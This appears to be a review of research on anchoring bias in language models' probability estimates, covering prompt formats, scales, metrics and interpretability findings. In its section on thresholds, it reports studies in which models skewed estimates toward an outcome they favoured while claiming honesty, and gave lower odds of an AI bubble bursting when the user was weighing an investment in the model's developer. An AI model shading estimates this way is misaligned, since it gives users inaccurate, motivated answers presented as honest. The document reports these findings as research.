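The researchers later repeated the marble test on newer OpenAI models, with 10,000 fresh examples for each, and reported the results in Kensho's *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025). GPT-5.2 always chose the more numerous colour, GPT-4.1 mini almost always chose the first one listed, and GPT-4o still had the smallest average error. OpenAI provides token probabilities for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 only when their reasoning is off, so the replication doesn't show what these models do when they reason first. The researchers didn't ask for a percentage in either test, but a model that can divide 99 by 197 would presumably state about 50% for the same bag.

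A researcher who needs a forced choice should ask each question with the options in both orders and average the results. Researchers can also check consistency by asking about the opposite claim. *BeliefScope* (2026) does this for two formats, a number from 0 to 100 and a choice between "false", "uncertain" and "true". It codes the three choices as 0, 1 and 2, so consistent answers to a claim and its negation add up to 2. A model that answers "true" to both gets a total of 4, which shows that it is agreeing with whatever it reads. A model that always answers "uncertain" also passes this check, so passing doesn't show that the answers are informative.

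For the numeric format, the *BeliefScope* prompt also specifies that the number must be the probability of the exact claim as written. This wording could prevent the confusion over "yes" and "no" in Nel's forecasting test.

### Removing "I don't know" and offering ranges

Removing the option to decline can change the count of "yes" answers without changing any probability. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 40 "yes", 35 "no" and 25 "I don't know". If it had to choose, those 25 might become 15 "yes" and 10 "no", raising the share of "yes" from 40% to 55%. The extra answers would probably be its least certain ones, since Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence helped predict when a model would decline. If an experimenter adds an anchor and removes "I don't know" at the same time, a rise in "yes" answers could come from either change.

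A percentage can express uncertainty but can't show what kind it is. A model may state 50% because it has good evidence that the chances are even or because it knows nothing about the subject. An anchor might well affect these cases differently, so it is worth asking the model in a separate conversation whether it has any relevant information.

Ranges such as 0–20%, 20–40% and 40–60% are easy to choose from but hide many shifts. A move from 62% to 78% stays within one range, while one from 79% to 81% crosses into the next. The limits are also numbers in the prompt, so they could act as anchors, and the order of the ranges may matter, as the order of the colours did. Verbal answers such as "likely" are also ranges, but without stated limits. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) has models convert eleven such expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", into numbers between 0 and 100. A researcher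 with verbal answers could do the same for each model instead of assuming that "likely" means 70%.

Asking a model for the probability of every range keeps more information than asking it for the best one. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested three ways of doing this on problems with three options, exactly one of which had to be true. When the prompt required the three probabilities to add up to 100%, their average error was 8.67 points. Dropping that requirement and rescaling the answers afterwards reduced the error to 7.40. Asking about each option in a separate conversation reduced it to 6.96, but that further gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Neither change reliably made the model's top option correct more often.

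### A bare number or reasoning first

Reasoning helps most when the correct probability can be calculated. In a later part of the study, Jhang gave four models problems that require Bayes' rule. Their average error was 5.05 points when they wrote one number directly and 0.76 points when the prompt told them to work through the arithmetic.

Predictions of human behaviour gave a different result. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua, 2026) asked models whether particular shoppers would do things such as redeem a coupon, then compared the predictions with what the shoppers did. In one format, the model answered yes or no immediately, and the researchers read the token probability of "yes". In the other, it wrote two to four sentences of reasoning before answering yes or no. The immediate answers ranked the shoppers better in 12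 of 13 comparisons, by 1.5 to 14.5 AUC points.

The largest losses were in models that the researchers, who work for Amity, had trained on related tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had no such training, lost little, with an AUC of 0.824 when it wrote a number first and 0.810 when it wrote prose first. An open model without special training did slightly better with reasoning on one task and slightly worse on two others. The researchers suggest that the written reasoning leaves out evidence the model would otherwise use. Where the loss was large, the rationales gave less weight to the most useful information about each shopper and often repeated stock phrases. But poorer ranking did not always mean poorer calibration, and some reasoned answers were better calibrated than the immediate ones.

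The effect of reasoning also depends on whether the steps suit the problem. In an exploratory experiment, Jhang had models write a starting probability, then the effect of the evidence, then a final estimate. This reduced the error of Nemotron 3.5, a large open model from NVIDIA, from 24.1 to 16.7 points on problems requiring Bayes' rule. On problems that only required a weighted average, the same steps raised GPT-4o mini's error from 13.7 to 28.5 points because they led the model to update a probability when no update was needed.

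In an anchoring test, asking for a bare number and asking for a number after reasoning are separate conditions, and each needs its own baseline. Many current models reason internally before they answer, even when asked for only a number, so the researcher should record the model's reasoning setting along with the prompt.

### Round numbers and the 0–20 scale

A scale from 0 to 100 has 101 whole numbers, but models use few of them. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to answer questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, then rate their confidence in each answer. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two versions of Meta's Llama 4 and two of Alibaba's Qwen3. Each model used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and its three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini gave "100" for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those answers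 were correct. GPT-5.2 gave "95" most often, for 42% of its answers, and 85% of those were correct.

This clustering can hide a small anchoring effect. If a model writes only multiples of five, a two-point increase in its underlying estimate might appear as a jump from 60% to 65% in 40% of the replies, with the rest unchanged. A single run per question could easily fail to show this change. The mean of repeated runs is a better summary than the median, which could also stay the same.

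Dai and Wang then varied the scale while labelling the lowest number "no confidence at all" and the highest "absolute certainty" each time. Their main measure, metacognitive efficiency, compares how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones with how well it performs the task itself. A value of 1 means that the confidence ratings capture all the information available, and 0 means that they carry none. They added Llama 3 8B to this comparison, and all seven models did best on a scale from 0 to 20:

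| Scale | Average efficiency, seven models | GPT-5.2 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 0–10 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 0–20 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 0–50 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 0–100 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.82 |

The advantage of 0–20 over 0–100 was statistically significant for every model, though it was only 0.03 for GPT-5.2. Dai and Wang checked two models at three temperatures, and the size of the advantage did not change with temperature. The 0–5 scale may have scored low partly because the measure counts confidence as high only above 90% or 95% of the scale, so only an answer of 5 qualifies.

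Each step on the 0–20 scale is worth five percentage points, so its 21 values correspond to the multiples of five that models already favour on 0–100. The scale therefore offers no finer distinctions than those replies do, but models spread their answers more evenly across it. On general-knowledge questions, GPT-5.2's replies were about as varied as if it had used three values equally often on 0–100 and seven on 0–20. A plausible reason is that 95 and 100 are habitual ways to express confidence, while 17 out of 20 is an ordinary number to write.

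Evidence that the 0–20 scale also improves calibration is weaker. With ten bins of equal width, GPT-5.2's ECE on general-knowledge questions was 0.082 on the 0–100 scale and 0.054 on the 0–20 scale. But when Dai and Wang put an equal number of answers in each bin, ECE was 0.051 on 0–100 and 0.048 on 0–20. Llama 4 Maverick showed the same pattern. Most of the apparent improvement in these two models therefore depends on how the bins divide a few heavily used numbers.

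Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 did more harm than the 0–20 scale did good. With a scale from 60 to 100, where 60 meant no confidence at all, efficiency fell in all six models, from an average of 0.77 to 0.58. GPT-5.2's efficiency dropped from 0.92 to 0.69, and its ECE doubled from 0.08 to 0.16. On this scale, "90" means (90 − 60)/40, or 75%, but the models' answers clustered even closer to the top instead of spreading downward. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's replies covered about 12 points on the usual scale and only 3 on this one. Raising the bottom to 20 made no significant difference.

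Unusual scales also produced invalid answers. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of replies fell clearly outside the permitted range, and well over half of the replies were still multiples of five. Even changing the scale from 0–100 to 0–97 slightly lowered every model's efficiency. Changing the limits to discourage round numbers may therefore produce worse data without eliminating round numbers.

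### Several estimates instead of one

Averaging several guesses by the same person can improve accuracy, so asking a model for several estimates at once might also help. Jhang compared asking for a single number with asking for five estimates, each weighted by the probability the model assigned to it. One question described Tomasz, a keen hiker who records every bird species he sees, and asked for the chance that he both drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gave 2% as a single number. In another conversation, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The weighted average is 1.925%, so the extra estimates hardly changed the answer.

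Across all the questions, the results did not generally favour five estimates. Jhang registered 45 tests in advance, not all of which compared formats. Only 11 still showed a clear direction in an analysis that gave missing replies the least favourable values. Just one showed an effect reliably larger than the smallest Jhang had considered important, and it went against five estimates. When gpt-oss-120B had already read that an event had happened, its stated probability for the event was about 10 points further below 100% with five estimates than with one. In Claude Sonnet 5.5, five estimates reduced the same error by about 4 points. A small or inconsistent effect could also explain the 34 failed tests, so they don't show that format has no effect.

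A follow-up experiment separated the request for weights from the use of the weights. It used four models, Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 26B, Nemotron 3.5 and Spark X2.6, and two kinds of problem with a known correct answer. One kind required Bayes' rule. The other presented the same facts as success rates or as failure rates and asked for the overall chance of success. The framing gap is the difference between the answers to the two versions. Average results, in percentage points, were:

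| Request | Error, Bayes' rule | Error, success or failure rates | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| Arithmetic, then one number | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Asking for weights raised the three measures by 2.75, 2.05 and 3.88 points. Jhang then averaged the estimates in the replies that contained weights, both with and without those weights. Using the weights lowered the three measures by only 0.05, 0.05 and 0.07 points. The damage therefore came almost entirely from the request, which led the models to write different estimates, rather than from the averaging. Researchers can't measure the effect of asking for weights by reweighting existing answers.

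Compared with asking for a single number, asking for several weighted estimates doubled the error on problems requiring Bayes' rule but reduced it on problems about success and failure rates. That reduction depended on one model, Gemma, whose error fell by 31.5 points. Without Gemma, the average error would have risen by 2.8 points. Some models also failed to follow the format. In an earlier experiment, Nemotron put its answer on a single line in 55 of 70 replies when the prompt asked for five estimates, but in only 5 of 70 when the prompt asked for one estimate first and then five in ascending order.

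### Why smaller scales helped in one study and hurt in another

Jhang also tested smaller scales, and the results seem to contradict those of Dai and Wang. On Bayes' rule problems that gave the facts as percentages, replacing the 0–100 scale with 0–13 or 0–15 raised the average error by 6.8 points. On problems that gave them as frequencies, the error rose by 8.2 points with the 0–13 scale and 11.5 with the 0–15 scale.

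Dai and Wang asked how confident a model was in an answer it had just given, and mainly measured whether right answers received higher confidence than wrong ones. A model could state half the correct probability every time and still rank its answers correctly. Jhang used problems that each had one correct probability and scored models by their distance from it, so halving every probability would make the score much worse.

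Conversion probably explains part of the difference. A model that calculates a probability of 64% can write "64" on the usual scale, but on a 0–13 scale it has to convert that to 8.32. Rounding to whole numbers would explain little, since it adds an average error of only about 2 percentage points on the 0–13 scale. Converting to a 0–20 scale is easier because each step is exactly five points, but Jhang did not test that scale. The models also differed. Jhang's scale experiment used the same four models as the test of weights, while Dai and Wang's included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In an earlier exploratory experiment by Jhang, Qwen3 8B made smaller errors on small scales in the Bayes' rule problems, but every model made larger errors on those scales in the problems about success and failure rates.

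When Jhang converted the replies back to percentages, the scale made no reliable difference to how often they matched a number in the problem. Before conversion, when the problem contained percentages, the share of replies that repeated one of its numbers fell from 31% on the 0–100 scale to 1% or 2% on the smaller ones, but a model can't write "40" on a scale that ends at 13. An experimenter who plants a 90% anchor and switches to a scale from 0 to 20 could wrongly conclude that the smaller scale had stopped the copying, since the number 90 would disappear from the replies even if the model moved to 18 out of 20.

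### A format for the test

A single percentage from 0 to 100 is the best main format for testing whether an anchor moves a stated probability. It is what a user would read, and it needs no conversion before calculating a Brier score or log-odds. Its main weakness is that answers cluster on certain values, which repeated runs can partly overcome. The advantage of a 0–20 scale is too small, and too closely tied to confidence in the model's own answers, to outweigh these benefits.

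For the bill, the prompt could ask for the probability that it becomes law by 31 December, as a whole number from 0 (certainly won't) to 100 (certainly will). It should ask for the number first and allow a short explanation afterwards. In Dai and Wang's pilot runs, about 8% of replies contained a range or a decimal when the prompt did not ask for a whole number. For very rare events, the prompt should allow decimals, because 0.2% and 0.4% would both round to 0. The prompt should not include example numbers, since a sample answer of "70" would itself be an anchor.

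A pilot of the plain prompt shows whether the stated probabilities have room to shift. If most of them are 95 or 100, the researcher needs harder questions. If the probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to far more or less than 100%, the model may be misreading the request or agreeing with whatever the prompt contains.

A second format can then test whether the result depends on the first. The 0–20 scale works well when the anchor is a percentage, because the model can't just repeat the anchor's digits and any shift has to appear despite the change of units. Each format needs its own baseline, and the shifts should be compared as percentages. A forced choice, with the options in both orders, belongs in the test only if the study is also meant to measure whether an anchor changes decisions. Its "yes" answers should go in a separate column from the probabilities.

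## Adding an irrelevant number and measuring the shift

With a baseline and an answer format in place, the researcher can add a number that carries no information and see whether the answer moves. The researcher asks the same question in three prompts. One contains only the question, one opens with a low irrelevant number, and one opens with a high one. For the bill, the low-anchor prompt could begin "A random-number generator has just produced 20", and the high-anchor prompt would have 80 instead. The prompts are otherwise identical, and each needs its own conversation, as in the baseline runs.

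The prompt should make clear that the number came from a source such as a slot machine or a random-number generator, since a bare "20%" could pass for somebody's forecast. An instruction to ignore the number belongs in a separate condition, because it might itself reduce the shift.

The sentence about the generator could also change the answer, whatever number it contains. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* controls for this by replacing the number with a string of X's of the same token length. Comparing the anchored prompts with this control isolates the number's effect, and comparing the control with the plain baseline measures the effect of the extra sentence.

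Many experiments first ask whether the true value is higher or lower than the anchor, as Tversky and Kahneman did. This question makes the model relate the anchor to the quantity, and may make the anchor look like a hint. If the model answers before giving its estimate, its answer also stays in the conversation. An experimenter who wants to test whether merely seeing a number shifts the estimate should omit the comparison or run it as a separate condition.

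### The anchoring index

The anchoring index expresses the shift as a fraction of the distance between the anchors:

Anchoring index = (answer with high anchor − answer with low anchor)/(high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose the model's average answer is 34% after the number 20 and 46% after the number 80. The index is (46 − 34)/(80 − 20), or 0.20. An index of 0 means the average answer was the same under both anchors, and an index of 1 means the averages differed by as much as the anchors did. A negative index means the higher anchor produced the lower average answer.

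The index can also use log-odds. The log-odds are −0.66 at 34% and −0.16 at 46%, a difference of 0.50. The anchors are at −1.39 and 1.39, a difference of 2.77, so the index is 0.50/2.77, or 0.18. The two versions nearly agree because all four numbers are well away from 0% and 100%. For an unlikely event, the same anchors might produce answers of 2% and 6%. The index would be only 0.07 in percentage points but 0.41 in log-odds, because the odds at 6% are roughly three times the odds at 2%.

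Random variation between runs limits how small an index a researcher can detect. If single answers have a standard deviation of 5.7 points, as in the earlier example of repeated runs, twenty runs under each anchor give the index a standard error of about 0.03. An index of 0.20 on one question would be too large to attribute to that variation. But it would be little evidence about other questions, so a general claim needs many questions as well as many runs.

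The index leaves out the baseline, so the same value can describe different effects. With a baseline of 40%, answers of 34% and 46% mean that each anchor pulled the answer six points toward itself. With a baseline of 30%, both answers are above the baseline, and the low anchor seems to have pushed the answer away from itself, though the cause may be the extra sentence rather than the number in it. If both anchors lower the answer by ten points, the index is zero even though the prompt had a large effect. Reports should therefore give the two shifts from the baseline next to the index.

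### Total variation distance

An anchor can change how often a model gives each answer without changing the average much. Total variation distance measures the change in the whole distribution:

Total variation distance = ½ Σ |Pᵢ − Qᵢ|

Here Pᵢ is the probability of answer i without the anchor and Qᵢ is its probability with the anchor. Suppose a model writes "30%", "40%" and "50%" with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and a high anchor changes those probabilities to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The distance is ½(0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.2, so a fifth of the probability has moved to different answers.

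The distance doesn't measure which way the answers moved. It would also be 0.2 if the probabilities had changed to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, even though the answers would have moved away from the high anchor. It also ignores how far apart the answers are, so moving probability from an answer of 40% to one of 50% counts the same as moving it from 40% to 90%.

Using written answers to estimate the distance takes many runs. If a model gives five answers equally often, two sets of twenty runs of the same prompt will differ by about 0.25 on average, by chance alone. The measure works better with token probabilities, which a researcher can read directly. With written answers, the fair comparison is between the distance caused by the anchor and the distance between two sets of baseline runs.

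### The same number from a random or a reliable source

In Experiment A, Jhang tested whether a number's stated source changes how much it shifts a model's answer. The main test used 50 factual questions with positive numerical answers. The high anchor was 1.5 times the true value, and the low anchor was the true value divided by 1.5. One version of the prompt said the number came from an unrelated random-number generator, then asked whether the answer was higher or lower. Another attributed the same number to a "reliable reference source". A third version had no anchor. Models answered every version both with one number and with five weighted estimates.

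Because these quantities have no upper limit, Jhang took logarithms:

Log anchoring index = [ln(answer with high anchor) − ln(answer with low anchor)]/[ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

The high anchor was always 2.25 times the low one, so the denominator is ln 2.25, or 0.81. A model that answered 110 under the high anchor and 100 under the low one would have an index of 0.12. Jhang defines source selectivity as the index for reliable numbers minus the index for random ones. It should be positive for a model that treats evidence sensibly, unless the model already knows the answer and can rightly ignore both numbers. Jhang reports that AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues, also separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones.

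OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small average indices for random anchors when they gave one number. Sonnet's index was not reliably above zero in a preregistered test. The small open model Qwen3-8B had an average index of about 0.95, so its typical answer under the high anchor was about 2.15 times its answer under the low anchor, almost the full ratio of 2.25.

Asking for five estimates had opposite effects on two models. It lowered Qwen3-8B's index from 0.946 to 0.338 but raised gpt-oss-120B's from 0.039 to 0.197. The high-to-low ratio of Qwen's answers fell from 2.15 to about 1.32, while that of gpt-oss rose from 1.03 to 1.17. Perhaps Qwen mostly repeated the anchor, and asking for several values reduced the repetition. A model that recalls a single correct answer has to invent alternatives when asked for five, which could give the anchor more influence. Jhang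 did not test either explanation, and these averages are descriptive, so they don't establish a general effect of the format.

### Why known answers hide anchoring

A model that knows Mahatma Gandhi died at 78 will probably write "78" whatever number comes first. Its index on that question is zero, which shows only that it knew the answer. If a set contains 30 such questions and 20 others on which the model has an index of 0.40, the average is 0.16. A newer model that knows 45 of the 50 answers would average 0.04 and look four times as resistant to anchoring, even if its index on the other five were still 0.40.

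Jhang used separate pilot questions to check whether the models already knew the answers. GPT-6.1 Sol and both settings of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash answered so many correctly that Jhang dropped their formal anchoring tests and reported only descriptive results. GPT-6.1 Sol's small anchoring index is therefore weak evidence that it resists anchoring. Prior knowledge can make a large difference. Anchors did not shift gpt-oss-120B's answers to general-knowledge questions, but its estimates of invented quantities were roughly equal to the anchors.

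The remedy is to choose questions whose answers the model can't recall, then check the baseline runs. If a model gives the exact true value nearly every time, the researcher should report that question separately. Forecasts of future events mostly avoid the problem, as long as their baselines leave room to shift.

### Confidence predicts resistance, accuracy does not

Knowing the answer might protect a model from anchoring because the answer is correct or because the model is sure of it. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, separated the two explanations. They used 50 factual questions and their original anchors from a collection of human anchoring studies. One question asked how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died. The low-anchor prompt first mentioned a slot machine that had stopped on 64. The high-anchor prompt used 79, and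 the control prompt didn't mention a slot machine.

Owusu and Feldman tested six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, three based on Meta's Llama and three on Alibaba's Qwen. Each family had a base model trained only to continue text, a version trained to follow instructions, and a distilled version trained on the output of the larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. For each question, they computed the token probabilities of nine fixed answers instead of having the models write their own, then adjusted the probabilities for length and rescaled them to sum to one. They defined certainty as the highest of the nine probabilities in the control prompt, and inaccuracy as the relative distance between the average answer and the truth.

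Greater certainty went with smaller shifts. The total variation distance was about 0.04 lower for each standard deviation increase in certainty, or 0.05 lower in a statistical model that allowed for differences between questions and between language models. Accuracy had no significant effect after controlling for certainty. A confidently wrong model shifted about as much as a confidently right one. The main results also held in a larger set of 99 questions. Accuracy did have a significant effect in one of the six separate analyses, for the instruction-tuned Qwen model, so the finding about accuracy is less certain for individual models than for the group.

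Part of the link between certainty and resistance may be arithmetic. Suppose there are two possible answers and an anchor lowers the log-odds of the favourite by 1. If the favourite started at 50%, it falls to 27%, a distance of 0.23. If it started at 95%, it falls only to 87%, a distance of 0.08. The same change in log-odds therefore produces a smaller distance when the starting distribution is more concentrated. Measuring the shift in log-odds as well would show how much of the link remains without this effect.

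The relationship between certainty and resistance was steeper and more consistent in the instruction-tuned and distilled models than in the base models. Among base models, certainty barely predicted resistance when Owusu and Feldman pooled the two families, but it did predict resistance within Llama and, less clearly, within Qwen. The two base models seem to express certainty on different scales.

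High anchors produced larger shifts than low ones overall, and the difference was significant in four of the six models when analysed separately. But not all shifts went toward the anchor. In the base models, at least 92% did. In the instruction-tuned models, 78% to 86% did for high anchors but only 50% to 64% for low ones. The tuned Qwen model shifted toward low anchors only about half the time, so its total variation distance partly measures general instability. The answer options may also have contributed to the difference between high and low anchors, since four of the nine options in the Gandhi question lie between 76 and 79, close to the high anchor. The later multiple-choice test in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* found larger shifts for high anchors in three of four models, but the tuned Llama model moved further toward low anchors.

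Certainty in this experiment is about which answer the model will write, not whether an event will happen. A model that writes "50%" in every run is very certain of its answer, even though 50% expresses complete uncertainty about whether the bill will pass. If the finding carries over to stated probabilities, an anchor should shift that model's answers less than those of a model whose answers range from 60% to 90%. A researcher could test this by grouping questions by how much the baseline answer varies between runs.

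### How common the effect is

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* tested the largest set of models and introduced a question set called SynAnchors. Its 60 "semantic" questions first ask whether, for example, the number of fjords in Norway is higher or lower than 2,500, then ask for an estimate in the same conversation. Its 40 "numerical" questions only mention an irrelevant number, as in "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about the weight of a pelican. The researchers chose questions that common models were unlikely to answer correctly and asked each one 100 times per condition.

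They counted a semantic question as anchored if the difference between high and low anchors was statistically significant and the anchoring index was above 0.4. For the numerical questions, they required a significant difference and an average change of more than 20%. Results for six of the eleven models were:

| Model | Average index, comparison questions | Comparison questions anchored | Slot-machine questions anchored |
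|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.618 | 47.7% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.394 | 38.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.475 | 48.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.340 | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.278 | 31.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning | 0.321 | 33.3% | 5.0% |

Larger models were generally less anchored, and the comparison questions affected them much more than an unrelated number did. The cited human studies report anchoring indices of about 0.4 to 0.6. Two of the eleven models were above that range, four were in it and five were below.

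The scoring probably inflates the figures for models whose answers to the same prompt vary. The researchers took the absolute value of each index, so an answer that moved away from the anchor counted as anchoring, and random differences didn't cancel out. For the slot-machine questions, they measured the average size of the change between pairs of answers, which includes random variation as well as any effect of the anchor. Requiring statistical significance limits this problem but doesn't remove it. All eleven models date from 2025 or earlier.

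### Does thinking longer help?

The two reasoning models in the SynAnchors test had the lowest overall rates of anchoring, 22% and 25%. This suggests that reasoning reduces anchoring, but the two models also differ from the others in size and training, and reasoning may help only by making a fact easier to recall. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested the effect of the amount of reasoning more directly, using management scenarios with no fact to recall.

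The study tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba for six biases, with five scenarios per bias. Each model chose an option on a 7- or 11-point scale ten times per condition. Kraishan scored anchoring as the difference between the average option with and without the anchor, divided by the length of the scale. Unlike an anchoring index, this score doesn't account for the distance between anchors. It averaged 0.163, or about 1.6 steps on an 11-point scale, and was positive in all seven models.

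More reasoning did not reliably reduce anchoring, and the reasoning models were not less biased than their counterparts across all six biases. The cleanest evidence comes from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, where Kraishan compared each model with reasoning on and off. For DeepSeek and Qwen, Kraishan compared a reasoning model with a related model without reasoning, so other differences in training could have contributed to the results.

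The amount of reasoning requested did not reliably predict how much the models did. Kraishan set limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens and recorded how many tokens each model used. Claude averaged 437, 575 and 620. GPT-5.1 used 116 to 118 at every setting. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoned even when asked not to, and with the limit at 1,024 tokens, 79% of R1's replies exceeded it. Reporting only the limits would have implied that GPT-5.1 was tested at three levels of reasoning, when it was tested at one. No model averaged more than about 3,400 tokens, so the results don't rule out a benefit from much longer reasoning.

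Kraishan also tried telling models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This reduced the anchoring effect in all five scenarios that tested it, but only by 0.015 on average, or roughly a tenth. Anchoring fell in five of the seven models. With five scenarios, the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Kraishan contrasts this with longer reasoning, which showed no benefit, but its test on anchoring used the same five scenarios and could easily have missed an effect that small.

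A finding from the SynAnchors study seems to conflict with Kraishan's. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning tended to mention the anchor less often on questions where there was little anchoring. That result is a correlation, whereas Kraishan changed the prompt. A model may discuss the anchor more when it has little other information, which is also when anchoring should be strongest.

### Thresholds and earlier scores

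Ordinary prompts often contain thresholds. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for estimates such as the total number of black spots on all living giraffes. The user added that, because of a bet with a friend, they would donate to a good cause if the estimate exceeded a stated threshold and to a bad one otherwise. The threshold was the model's own median answer without the bet. A second version kept the threshold but swapped the causes.

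An unbiased model's estimates should fall on the good side half the time. Betley and colleagues rescaled the share of good-side answers so that 50% became 0 and 100% became 1. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, so roughly 90% of their estimates triggered the good donation. GPT-5.6 scored lowest among the leading models, at 0.16, or 58% of its estimates.

In one run, the threshold was 40 million and a lower answer favoured the good cause. The summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning started at 54 million, went down through 52.6, 48 and 41 million with repeated claims to be honest, and settled on 36 million. The threshold worked as a target to get below rather than as an anchor, which would have drawn the estimate toward 40 million.

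The design was meant to exclude anchoring. If the threshold pulled estimates toward it equally in both versions, it would help the good cause in one and hurt it in the other, and the effects would cancel in the average. To measure anchoring instead, a researcher could average the two versions at a low threshold, do the same at a high one, and compare the results. The preference for the good cause would largely cancel, leaving the effect of the number. A researcher who uses only one threshold and one consequence can't separate anchoring from that preference.

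In another part of the study, models did estimate the probability of an event, but without an anchor. Claude models gave a lower chance that the AI bubble would burst within five years when the user was considering an investment in Anthropic than when the user mentioned another company. An irrelevant detail can therefore shift stated probabilities even when it is not a number.

Earlier scores are another common source of numbers. Companies often use one language model to grade another's work, and the grade from one round may remain in the prompt for the next. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. One prompt contained only the text and the grading criteria. Another described the text as a revision. A third also gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which was really a random number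 between 0 and 3.99.

Scores fell in the third condition for seven of the eight models. The average drop from the plain prompt was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-4.1, and 0.01 for Llama 3.1 8B, which was indistinguishable from zero. With a pass mark of 4, Claude's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. The earlier scores were all below the pass mark, so the experiment doesn't show whether high earlier scores would raise grades.

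Kapetanovic and colleagues point out that the prompt with the earlier score also introduced an attempt number and changed the layout of the information about the text, so the result does not isolate the effect of the earlier score. They suggest adding a matching prompt with an irrelevant number as a control. Nothing available to the models showed that the score was random, either, so lowering a grade after being told that a previous judge gave 2 out of 5 may be a reasonable use of apparent evidence.

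On one creative-writing text, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.00 to 4.80 when the prompt called it a revision, and to 4.36 when the prompt also included the attempt number and earlier score. The token probability that the score began with "4" rose from 0.07 to nearly 1, almost regardless of whether the earlier score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. An anchoring index based on that probability would therefore be close to zero, despite the large drop from the baseline. On a summarization text, GPT-4.1's score rose by 0.27 points per point of the earlier score, but the average remained 0.43 below the baseline. In both cases, detecting the overall drop requires a prompt without an earlier score.

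Earlier judgments without numbers also had an effect. GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages into three categories, on a sample that another model had originally labelled correctly. Its accuracy was 76% without a previous label and 68% when the prompt contained a wrong one. This makes it more likely that at least part of the drop in scores comes from following an earlier judgment rather than from anchoring on a number.

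### Where anchors act

Changes in the answers don't reveal which part of the prompt caused them. Valencia-Clavijo divided each prompt into four parts: a scene such as a roulette wheel, a question comparing the percentage with the anchor, a request for an estimate, and the anchor itself. The experiment ran the model on all 16 combinations of present and missing parts, recording the log-probability of each possible answer. Eight combinations lack the anchor. Adding the anchor to each of those eight and averaging the changes gives its Banzhaf value, a measure from game theory of how much one player contributes to a group:

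Banzhaf value of the anchor = (1/8) Σ [log-probability with the anchor − log-probability without it]

Valencia-Clavijo then compared the values for high and low anchors. A difference of 0.69 means that the high anchor multiplies an answer's probability by about twice as much as the low one does. In the six small open models, answers mostly moved toward the anchors, but the Banzhaf values did not always change in the same direction. A shift in the answers therefore doesn't prove that the anchor part of the prompt contributed more. The anchor appears in both the scene and the comparison, and the method can't show which mention matters. It describes how the output depends on the prompt but doesn't identify any process inside the model.

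Other experiments intervene inside the model. Language models like Llama are transformers, networks that process text in a series of layers. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* ran Llama 3.1 8B normally, ran it again on a corrupted input, and then restored the original internal values one place at a time to see which ones influenced the answer. The values at the anchor and at the words "higher" and "lower" had much influence only before the middle layers, and even there no more than the values at the tokens naming the subject of the question. The test covered only ten questions, all chosen because they had produced anchoring.

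*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* covers more questions and a second family of models. The researchers turned 100 factual questions into multiple-choice problems with nine options, then measured the difference between the model's internal scores for the correct option and the option equal to the anchor. The anchor reduced that difference in all four models tested, which were base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Qwen.

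They then estimated how much each connection between the model's components contributed to the change. To test a selected set of connections, they kept those connections' internal values from the prompt with X's and replaced all other values with those from the anchored prompt. If the selected connections carry the effect, the correct option should regain its lead. On a scale where 1 means full recovery of the lead with very few parts, the best method for connections scored 0.92 to 0.97, while the best for whole components scored 0.60 to 0.71. The effect therefore seems to depend more on connections between components than on a few components that could be switched off.

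Within each model, low and high anchors acted at almost the same depths, so they probably share much of the same mechanism. The important connections were mostly in earlier layers in the Llama family, which agrees with the SynAnchors result. In the Qwen family they were in the middle and later layers, so anchoring does not always happen early. Instruction tuning left the depth roughly unchanged but changed which connections mattered most.

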